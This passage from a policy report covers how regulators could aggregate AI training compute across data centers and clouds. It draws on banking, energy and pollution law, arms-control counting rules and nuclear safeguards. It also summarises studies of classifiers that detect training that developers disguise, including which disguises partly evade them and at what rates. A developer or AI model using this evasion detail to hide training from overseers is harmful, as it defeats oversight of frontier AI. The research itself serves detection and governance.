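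For share C, 100 days of use come to 9.6 million H100-hours. Multiplying by an H100's peak speed gives an upper limit of $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, the total is $1.4 \times 10^{25}$. Both figures exceed the EU's threshold for a single model but fall short of California's. The bill for those hours doesn't show whether the chips trained one model, twenty or none.

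Identifying a customer is simple for one provider but difficult when the customer uses several. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme in which each provider issues warnings when a customer reaches set fractions of a threshold. A customer with accounts at four providers could stay below the warning level at each, so the providers have to combine their counts. They also need to know who ultimately owns each customer, since two customers with different names may have the same parent company.

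RAND concluded in a 2025 study that customer identification depends on information about who the user is and what the user intends, not on compute thresholds. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends that the US government also monitor use below the threshold, partly to look for signs of structuring.

American law doesn't yet require much of this. According to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to set up customer identification programs, report on them to the department, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. ChinaTalk criticized the proposal for giving no technical threshold for a worrying model beyond "at least tens of billions of parameters". In June 2026, CNAS, a Washington think tank, wrote that providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers or share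 that information with the government. Large providers probably know who their biggest customers are, but CNAS considers this informal knowledge insufficient.

Customers can rent chips across borders, so a total that counts only one country's providers would miss any compute they rent elsewhere. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that rented compute is sufficient for training frontier models, and that Chinese companies can legally lease it from clouds in the United States or in third countries.

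### Recognizing training from the outside

Providers also need to recognize training when a customer declares a different workload. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that classifiers had identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when customers cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested them against customers who tried to hide their training. Several researchers have since run such tests.

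In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and trained a classifier to separate training from other work. Then they alternated between inventing disguises and improving the classifier, over five rounds and 20 families of disguise. They tested the classifier on each family after training it on all the others.

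The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time overall. It detected between 43 and 87 percent of new disguises by an opponent who had studied an earlier version of it, but at least 99.6 percent of attempts to hide training on several GPUs at once. That is encouraging for a regulator of large runs, although the biggest test machine had only eight GPUs.

Rahman and Tajdari see their work as the missing foundation for Seferis and Fist's proposal. They write that the defense against structuring would fail if customers could disguise training from their own provider. Their classifier, however, needs readings that nobody can falsify. A cloud customer usually can't alter the readings, but the developer who owns A1 controls all of its software and could alter them unless the chips signed them in protected hardware.

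Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when most jobs are not training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier finds 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flags 3.06 percent of everything else. If a provider ran 1,000 jobs, 50 of them training, the classifier would flag about 49 of the training jobs and 29 others, so more than a third of the flags would be wrong.

Measuring power from outside the chip avoids the problem of false readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recorded the current to a single NVIDIA H200 ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, a classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. The researchers also tried four ways to disguise training as inference. For three of them, a strengthened classifier caught at least 99 percent of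 the attempts without having seen that disguise before.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked at one power meter for a whole facility. Fitting a probe to every chip would be a huge job in a building with 14,850 of them. During synchronous training, chips draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange gradients. The researchers used a method from sonar to follow this regular cycle as its speed drifts.

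In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training and raised false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute observations. At that rate, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. For day-long observations, Kimpson and colleagues allowed only one false alarm per thousand runs. Seven of the eight disguises they tested did not defeat the method. The strongest version of the eighth hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87 percent of such runs within a day. In small training experiments, this disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent.

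The tests used no data from a real data center, and other machines with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. The method searches for cycles that repeat 0.3 to 1.7 times a second, but the run on A1 and B takes one step every 30 seconds. To detect that run, a verifier would have to extend the search to slower cycles or look for faster patterns within each step.

All three classifiers detect whether some chips are training. To detect structuring, a regulator also has to know whether A1 and B are training the *same* model. Power readings might help, because two sites that synchronize at every step should show the same rhythm. Pools that exchange updates every 100 steps run independently between exchanges, so their rhythms can differ. For a firmer answer, the regulator needs the run records, or a rule for what to assume when there are none.

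### The four choices in an aggregation rule

An aggregation rule has to specify whose compute it adds up. Under an ownership test, the developer's total is 180,000 H100-equivalents, which excludes C because the cloud provider owns it. A control test adds C because the developer decides what runs there. A common-purpose test also counts the chips of a partner company that trains part of the same model, but the regulator then needs evidence of an agreement between the two companies. One law can mix these tests. SB 53 includes the revenue of affiliated companies when deciding whether a developer is large, but it totals compute for each model.

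The rule also has to specify how far apart holdings can be and still count together. Any limit between 1 and 1,000 kilometers keeps A1 and A2 together and cuts off B. Since B can train with A1 despite the distance, a distance limit has no technical basis in a rule about training. It makes more sense in a rule about inspections or electricity supply, where the regulator cares about location.

The period over which compute is added up can matter just as much. Running every chip in all four pools for a day at 40 percent of peak speed produces $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a sixteenth of California's threshold, so a daily total would never reach it. Over the 18 months that Seferis and Fist assume, about 5,300 H100-equivalents training without a break would reach $10^{26}$ operations. A much longer period would start to combine compute from several generations of unrelated models.

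Finally, the rule must specify which model the work counts toward. Erben and colleagues warn that developers now update models so often that it is difficult to distinguish a new model from a modified one. If every modified model carried over the full total of the original, a university that slightly adjusted the model from A1 and B would be responsible for $4.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations. But a developer could reset the count whenever it liked if modified models started from zero. The Commission's guidelines contain a compromise for companies that modify someone else's model. As a rough guide, such a company becomes a provider in its own right if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

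### Wording from other laws

In other fields, US law has several rules meant to stop people from dividing things to stay below a limit. Agencies and courts have revised some of these rules, so a drafter who borrows wording should start from the version in force.

Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Under 31 CFR 1010.313, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash paid out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank's domestic branches all count as one institution. The phrase "by or on behalf of" would be useful in a compute rule because it covers a customer who works through somebody else. The knowledge requirement is a weakness because each bank adds up only the transactions it knows about, and a cloud provider would likewise add up only the compute it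 knows about.

US law covers the remaining cases by making it a separate offense to structure cash transactions to evade the reports, at any number of banks or on any number of days. The bank adds up the transactions, and prosecutors assess intent. An AI rule could divide the work in the same way, so that a provider doesn't have to guess why a customer has two accounts.

Small power plants present a problem closer to that of A1 and B. American law gives plants of up to 80 megawatts advantages in selling their electricity, which tempts developers to describe one big wind or solar farm as several small ones. Under 18 CFR 292.204, as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission amended it in 2020, the capacities of plants are added together if the plants use the same energy source, have the same or affiliated owners, and are at the same site. The rule treats plants within one mile of each other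 as being at the same site and plants ten miles or more apart as being at separate sites. For distances in between, the Commission presumes that the sites are separate, but an opponent can rebut this with evidence such as shared equipment, permits or financing.

A1 and A2 are about 0.6 miles apart, so this rule would always join them. B is about 620 miles away, so the rule would never include it, even with evidence of joint training. The rule's distances are useless for AI training, but its structure is worth copying. It gives a fixed answer in clear cases and specifies who has to prove what in doubtful ones.

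The air pollution permit rule in 40 CFR 52.21 treats polluting activities as one source if they belong to the same industrial group, are under common control, and stand on "contiguous or adjacent" properties. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA*, the Environmental Protection Agency argued that a gas plant and its wells were adjacent because they worked together, although the wells were spread over some 43 square miles. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2012, holding that "adjacent" refers to physical closeness. A drafter who wants B to count because it trains with A1 must therefore write that into the definition rather than rely on a court to read a word about location broadly.

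The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's security rule for radioactive sources, 10 CFR Part 37, takes yet another approach. It treats sources as aggregated if breaking through a single physical barrier would give access to a dangerous total. For a mixture of materials, the total is a sum of fractions:

$$\sum_i \frac{a_i}{A_i} \geq 1$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of material $i$ and $A_i$ its threshold. The thresholds for cobalt-60 and iridium-192 are 0.3 and 0.8 terabecquerels. A store with 0.2 of the first and 0.4 of the second reaches 1.17 and falls under the rule, though neither material would on its own. A similar sum could combine unlike computing resources, such as processing speed and memory.

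The barrier test depends on what a thief could reach, whatever the owner intends. The nearest equivalent in computing would be to check whether one login or scheduling program can start a single job across several pools. If one program controls A1, A2 and B, they would count together as 180,000 H100-equivalents even while they do separate work. This total would suit a rule about what a developer could train, but it would overstate the compute the developer actually used in a training run.

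| Wording | Distance | Period | Result for the four pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reports | None | One business day | All four, if one body sees all the records, but never more than $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations |
| Small power plants | Always joined within 1 mile, never from 10 miles | None | A1 and A2 together; B always separate |
| Air permits | "Contiguous or adjacent" | None | A1 and A2 together; B separate |
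| Radioactive sources | One physical barrier | None | Four separate pools, if each building has its own locks |

### A sample rule

The following draft combines the more useful parts of these laws. It uses California's threshold.

1. A developer must report every model whose training compute exceeds $10^{26}$ operations.
2. Training compute includes all operations that helped to set the model's parameters or to generate data for its training, at any location and on any date.
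3. It includes work by the developer, by any company under common control with it, and by anyone acting on their behalf, whoever owns the chips.
4. If a model started from another model's parameters or absorbed them later, the other model's training compute counts too. The exception is a model from an unrelated company, if the new work takes less than a third of the compute that the other model took.
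5. Where run records are missing or incomplete, the regulator presumes that all training by one group of companies within any 18 months contributed to one model. The group can rebut this with records that account for its chips' time.
6. Nobody may divide, relabel or disguise work in order to avoid a report.

The fifth clause reverses the presumption in the power plant rule because the developer, not the regulator, has the records. For its rebuttal, the group could use the same accounting of chip-hours that would show that no other run exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes this method. Arms control treaties sometimes go further and set a count that nobody can rebut.

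Suppose A1 and B train one model for 30 days, while C generates some of its training data and A2 serves users with an older model. A1 and B each perform $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is below the threshold. Adding C's $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ brings the total to $1.27 \times 10^{26}$, so the developer has to report the model. B's work counts despite its distance, and C's counts even though a cloud company owns C. A2's work doesn't count because it doesn't contribute to the new model.

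The rule would produce a false positive if A1 and A2 trained two unrelated models for 30 days and a storage failure destroyed A2's records. Neither model would come close to the threshold, but the fifth clause would add their compute together, and the developer would have to report a model of $1.23 \times 10^{26}$ operations that doesn't exist. An inspector could clear this up fairly quickly by examining the two finished models, but the developer would bear the cost of the investigation. A company that trains dozens of small models would have a strong reason to keep good records.

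The rule would also miss some models. Suppose the developer trains a model in A1 for 30 days on data bought from an unrelated company. The seller used $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to generate the data with its own model, for sale to anybody. Since the seller wasn't acting on the developer's behalf, the rule counts only the $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in A1, although generating the data and training the model took $1.12 \times 10^{26}$ in total. Drafters could extend the third clause to data that a developer buys, but the developer may be unable to find out how much compute the seller used, and ten customers of the same seller would each have to count all of that compute.

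## Counting and attribution rules from arms control

The sample rule's fifth clause presumes that all of a group's training went into one model until the group's records prove otherwise. Arms control treaties often use a stricter attribution rule, which assigns an agreed count to a visible object, whatever it actually contains. Negotiators choose such rules when they can't see what they want to limit. A satellite photo can show a missile silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. Similarly, a verifier at building A2 can easily count racks and cables but can't tell from them whether the chips are training with site B.

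### SALT II: counting by type

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. Neither country ratified it, but both observed it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty's text (*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, American Presidency Project) allowed each side 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers at first, and 2,250 later. Within that total, it set a separate limit of 820 launchers for land-based missiles that carry several warheads and send each to a different target.

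SALT II counted launchers, such as silos, instead of missiles. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that if a treaty limited only missiles, a country could keep its empty silos and, without inspections, secretly put extra missiles in them. Under a limit on launchers, a country could still fire one missile and load another into the same silo, so the treaty also banned rapid-reload systems and the storage of surplus missiles at launch sites.

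The parties decided which launchers held multiple-warhead missiles by type, because each side could watch the other's test flights from a distance but couldn't look inside a silo. If a country had tested a missile type with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Every launcher of a type tested with such missiles counted as holding one. The Soviet SS-19 had flown with one warhead and with several, so even a launcher holding a single-warhead SS-19 counted toward the limit of 820.

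This rule caused problems at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Iklé's 1976 *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* reported that the fields had 180 launchers, all of the type the United States associated with the SS-19. Some held an older missile, the SS-11, but American intelligence had no firm evidence of how many. Soviet negotiators said that most of the missiles there did not have independently aimed warheads.

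In September 1977 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told President Carter that the United States had "artificially contrived" the issue, since visible features distinguished the two kinds of launcher. But he agreed to count all the launchers at both fields within the 820, as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records. He called the decision painful and tied it to Carter's assurance that the treaty would not restrict multiple warheads on the largest Soviet missiles.

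If most of the launchers still held single-warhead missiles, the agreed count was wrong for at least 91 of them, or 11 percent of the 820-launcher limit. The United States accepted this error in exchange for a count it could verify. The Soviet Union could accept the loss because it was still well below the limit, with 576 land-based multiple-warhead launchers in November 1978, according to data reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

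The parties also tried to prevent new look-alike launchers. Any launcher that a country built or substantially changed after the treaty took effect had to show from the outside which kind of missile it was for. An aircraft could be left out of its type's count if it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features that proved it couldn't do the job for which that type was counted. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 tanker aircraft such features within six months so that they wouldn't count as bombers.

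The U.S. arms control agency's verification report, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), conceded that some cheating under these rules might go undetected. It argued that small violations would not change the strategic balance and that the United States would discover large ones in time to respond. The report also relied on potential cheaters being cautious, because a detection chance of just under 50 percent, which seems low to a verifier, looks like a serious risk to an official planning a violation.

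### START I: a fixed number for each type

START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads without requiring anyone to count them. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes the method. Each side counted the other's launchers and bombers, assumed that every launcher held a missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads attributed to the type:

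$$W = \sum_i n_i\,a_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of deployed launchers or bombers of type $i$, and $a_i$ is the number of warheads in an agreed database.

For most missiles, $a_i$ was the largest number of warheads the type had carried in a test. This rule can cause large errors. According to SALT II's agreed statements, the United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven warheads but never deployed it with more than three. The missile's 550 launchers would have counted as 3,850 warheads at the tested maximum, although they held at most 1,650. START I reduced this problem by letting the parties negotiate the number for each existing type.

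New types raised the opposite concern. At the 1977 hearings Senator John Glenn asked how anyone would know that a missile tested with four or five warheads didn't have room for 50. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* contains two answers. The count for a test flight included every maneuver for releasing a warhead, even if the missile released nothing. Some new types also had a minimum count based on their lifting power:

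$$a \geq \left\lfloor \frac{0.4\,T}{m} \right\rfloor$$

where $T$ is the weight that the missile can carry and $m$ is the weight of the lightest warhead it has flown with. A new missile that can carry 1,050 kg and has flown with one 100 kg warhead would count as having at least four.

Bombers counted as fewer warheads than they could carry. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads but could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one counted as 8 but could carry up to 16. These rules covered 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers, which together counted as 2,940 warheads but could carry 5,880. Nuclear bombers without such missiles counted as one warhead each, even if they had room for 16 or more weapons. Negotiators tolerated these undercounts partly because bombers take hours to reach their targets and so are poorly suited to a surprise attack.

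START I overcounted missiles in some cases, because a silo counted as full until its owner destroyed it. The United States had emptied 100 silos by 2008, but they stayed in the total. A country could lower the number of warheads attributed to some missile types, but it had to do more than remove warheads. If land-based missiles of the same type had different attributed numbers, the country had to keep them at different bases. After a larger reduction, it had to destroy the platform that had held the warheads and install a new one. These conditions made it harder to put the warheads back in secret.

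### New START: real warheads and nominal bombers

The parties trusted each other more when they signed New START in 2010. They limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, counted the warheads actually on each missile. Each country declared its total every six months. Ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, receive a list of the warheads on each missile there, and choose one missile or three bombers to check. If 10 percent of missiles carried an undeclared warhead, ten random missile checks would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one.

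The treaty still attributed one warhead to each heavy bomber. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector would have found none, and the parties needed an arbitrary figure. A fleet of 60 bombers with room for 20 cruise missiles each would count as 60 warheads but could carry 1,200. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* argued that, because of this rule, the treaty might not reduce the number of operational warheads at all.

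The earlier Moscow Treaty, signed in 2002, had no counting rules. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but did not define the term. The United States counted bomber weapons stored at bases with deployed bombers, while Russia counted no bomber weapons, so the two totals measured different things. Two developers' reports on "clusters" could differ in the same way if the rule didn't define the word.

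New START expired on February 5, 2026, because its text allowed an extension of no more than five years, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Inspections had stopped in March 2020, early in the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Since the treaty expired, neither country has had a duty under it to limit its forces, exchange data or admit inspectors. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. But satellites can't confirm how many warheads are on a missile, so without inspections the two countries can verify little more than the launchers that SALT II counted.

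### Chemical plants: nested units

A missile is a single object, but a company can spread chemical production over several reactors and buildings, much as a developer spreads training over several pools. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this by defining three nested levels. A unit is the set of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. A plant is a fairly self-contained area or building with one or more units. A plant site is one or more plants in one place under one operational control.

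The level at which amounts count together depends on the chemical:

| Chemicals | Level at which amounts count together | Threshold or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | The whole country | At most 1 tonne at any time, for permitted purposes |
| Most of Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | One plant | Declaration above 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | One plant | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year |
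| Most other synthetic organic chemicals | One plant site | Declaration above 200 tonnes a year |

Suppose two plants on the same site each make 0.7 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year. The site makes 1.4 tonnes, but neither plant passes the threshold, so the company doesn't have to declare the site. If each plant instead makes 120 tonnes of an ordinary organic chemical, the company does have to declare the site, because that threshold applies to the site's total of 240 tonnes. Two distant sites never count together under these thresholds, even if one company runs both. Governments partly make up for this by declaring national totals for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals.

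In the four-pool example, A1 and A2 would be two plants on one plant site, and B would be another plant site. C would belong to the cloud provider's plant site, because the provider has operational control of the building. With a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents per plant, the developer would declare nothing. With the same threshold per plant site, it would declare the campus containing A1 and A2, at 120,000. Only a company-wide total would cover a run on A1 and B, just as the convention's one-tonne limit covers every laboratory in a country.

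### Nuclear material: accounts and detection goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its safeguards use a different unit for each task:

| Unit | Definition | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | A reactor, a plant such as an enrichment plant, a separate store, or another place that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" (1 kg of plutonium, for example) | Decides which installations need a full design description |
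| Site | The area that a country marks out around a facility, including nearby buildings that provide essential services | Decides where inspectors can ask for wider access, in countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol |
| Material balance area | An area where the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays | Keeps the accounts |
| Significant quantity | The approximate amount from which a country might make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Sets the goal for detection |

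For each material balance area, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

$$\text{MUF} = PB + X - Y - PE$$

$PB$ is the measured stock at the beginning of the period, $X$ the additions, $Y$ the removals and $PE$ the measured stock at the end.

A country must still keep these accounts when it divides material among several facilities. If it keeps 9 kg of plutonium in three facilities with 3 kg each, no facility has a significant quantity, but every operator still has to account for its share. The agency can also inspect several facilities at the same time, to keep operators from borrowing material from one facility to fill a gap in another, which would lead inspectors to count it twice.

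A regulator could keep similar accounts for chips. Suppose A2 starts a quarter with 14,850 GPUs, receives 200 and sends 150 out for repair. It should end the quarter with 14,900. If inspectors find only 13,415, then 1,485 are missing, equivalent to 6,000 H100s. Inspecting A1 on the same day would stop the developer from moving GPUs between the buildings to fill the gap.

The regulator would also need an equivalent of the significant quantity. About 5,300 H100-equivalents can perform $10^{26}$ operations in 18 months, so the missing GPUs would be enough for a run above California's threshold. But half as many chips could reach the same total in twice the time, whereas a quantity of plutonium doesn't grow while it is held. A significant quantity for compute therefore has to include a period as well as a number of chips.

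### Attributing counts to the four pools

The nuclear treaties suggest several rules for deciding how much of the developer's compute to count as one cluster. In the results below, A1 and B together train one model, and A2 serves users.

| Borrowed rule | Result | Error that the rule accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II's type rule: every pool with a scale-across port counts as joined | 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 184,000 if C's building has such a port | Includes A2; misses partners that train over the internet |
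| START I's fixed numbers: every Rubin rack counts as full | About 4,070 for C's 14 racks | Includes 18 GPUs that C's developer doesn't rent |
| New START's bomber rule: a pool declared for serving users counts as a tenth of its capacity | 126,000 for A1, A2 and B | Misses 54,000 if A2 secretly joins the run |

The first rule needs a physical definition of a scale-across port, such as any port on the training network whose fiber leaves the building. An inspector could then apply the rule without knowing what the port carries or how the operator configured it. For C, the rule should add only the chips that the developer rents.

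If the developer objects that A2 only serves users, the regulator can treat A2 like the launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk and count it in full. SALT II's treatment of tanker aircraft suggests a more generous rule, under which the regulator could exclude A2 if a visible difference proved that it couldn't train with the other pools. The developer might remove the 1,000 links to A1 and leave only a slow connection for users. But a connection fast enough to serve users could still carry low-communication training, so removing the links would be much weaker evidence than the Soviet tankers' altered features.

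A rule that lets a developer reduce a pool's count could copy START I's conditions for removing warheads. The developer would have to remove fibers and optical parts rather than just change switch settings, which it could reverse in seconds. Pools with different counts would have to occupy separate buildings, which C can't do while it shares a building with other customers. A limit on stored chips and spare ports, such as the eight at B, would be the counterpart to SALT II's ban on reload equipment.

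Most of these rules count capability instead of use, so they suit an agreement about what a developer *could* train. New START is the closer precedent for a law about the compute used to train a particular model. It combined declarations of actual numbers with inspections, which is similar to combining training-run records with random checks. The declared numbers were useful only because inspectors could open a missile and check them.

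### Objections

Chips are harder to monitor than fixed missile silos because they are small, numerous and portable. SALT II limited each side to 2,250 launchers and bombers, while the three large pools alone contain 44,550 GPUs. A few people can carry a server out of a building. MIRI's work on hidden nodes shows that an evader could also spread chips over thousands of small rooms.

A longer list doesn't by itself make sampling harder. If 10 percent of the entries are false, 29 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, whether the list contains 700 missiles or 14,850 GPUs. But checking a list doesn't reveal chips missing from it. Shavit's proposed directory would cover new chips from the factory onward, much as START I counted land-based missiles from the time they left the production plant.

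In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had managed. The preparation includes secure ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and an early verification system that governments could extend later. This conclusion applies to AI development on thousands of specialized chips, so it offers less reassurance about small hidden nodes.

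Another objection is that operators can reconfigure chips and networks quickly. A bomber needs time and ground crews before it can carry nuclear weapons, whereas A2 could switch from serving users to training as soon as its operator loads new software. A discount like the one for bombers is therefore riskier for a pool of chips. Counting installed capability avoids this problem, but it treats many ordinary commercial data centers as training sites.

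SALT II's type rule also depended on tests that the other side could observe. Training across distant pools needs no special hardware that would distinguish a "tested" type. Google's run across four regions could count as a test for every pool with a few gigabits per second of external bandwidth, and the type would then include most data centers. A drafter would have to narrow the type with a minimum size or link speed.

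The tolerance for small violations may not carry over either. American officials could accept some undetected missiles because they already had a large arsenal and could build more. Under a ban on large training runs, a single hidden run might defeat the agreement. Missing one model matters less under a reporting law, because the regulator still has its other information.

Developers may also refuse counts that they know to be wrong. Gromyko accepted one in a bargain that gave his government something else. Parties to an AI agreement could bargain similarly, for instance by setting a higher limit in exchange for counting A2 in full. A company under a national law cannot make such a bargain, which is a reason to let it rebut the count with good records.

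Agreed counts go out of date as training methods and chips improve. SALT II and START I each had a standing commission where the parties could settle questions about new weapons and ambiguous cases. A similar body for AI could update the number of H100-equivalents counted per rack and the link speed at which pools count as joined. It would have to work faster than those commissions did, because better compression can cut the bandwidth that training needs without any change to the cables.
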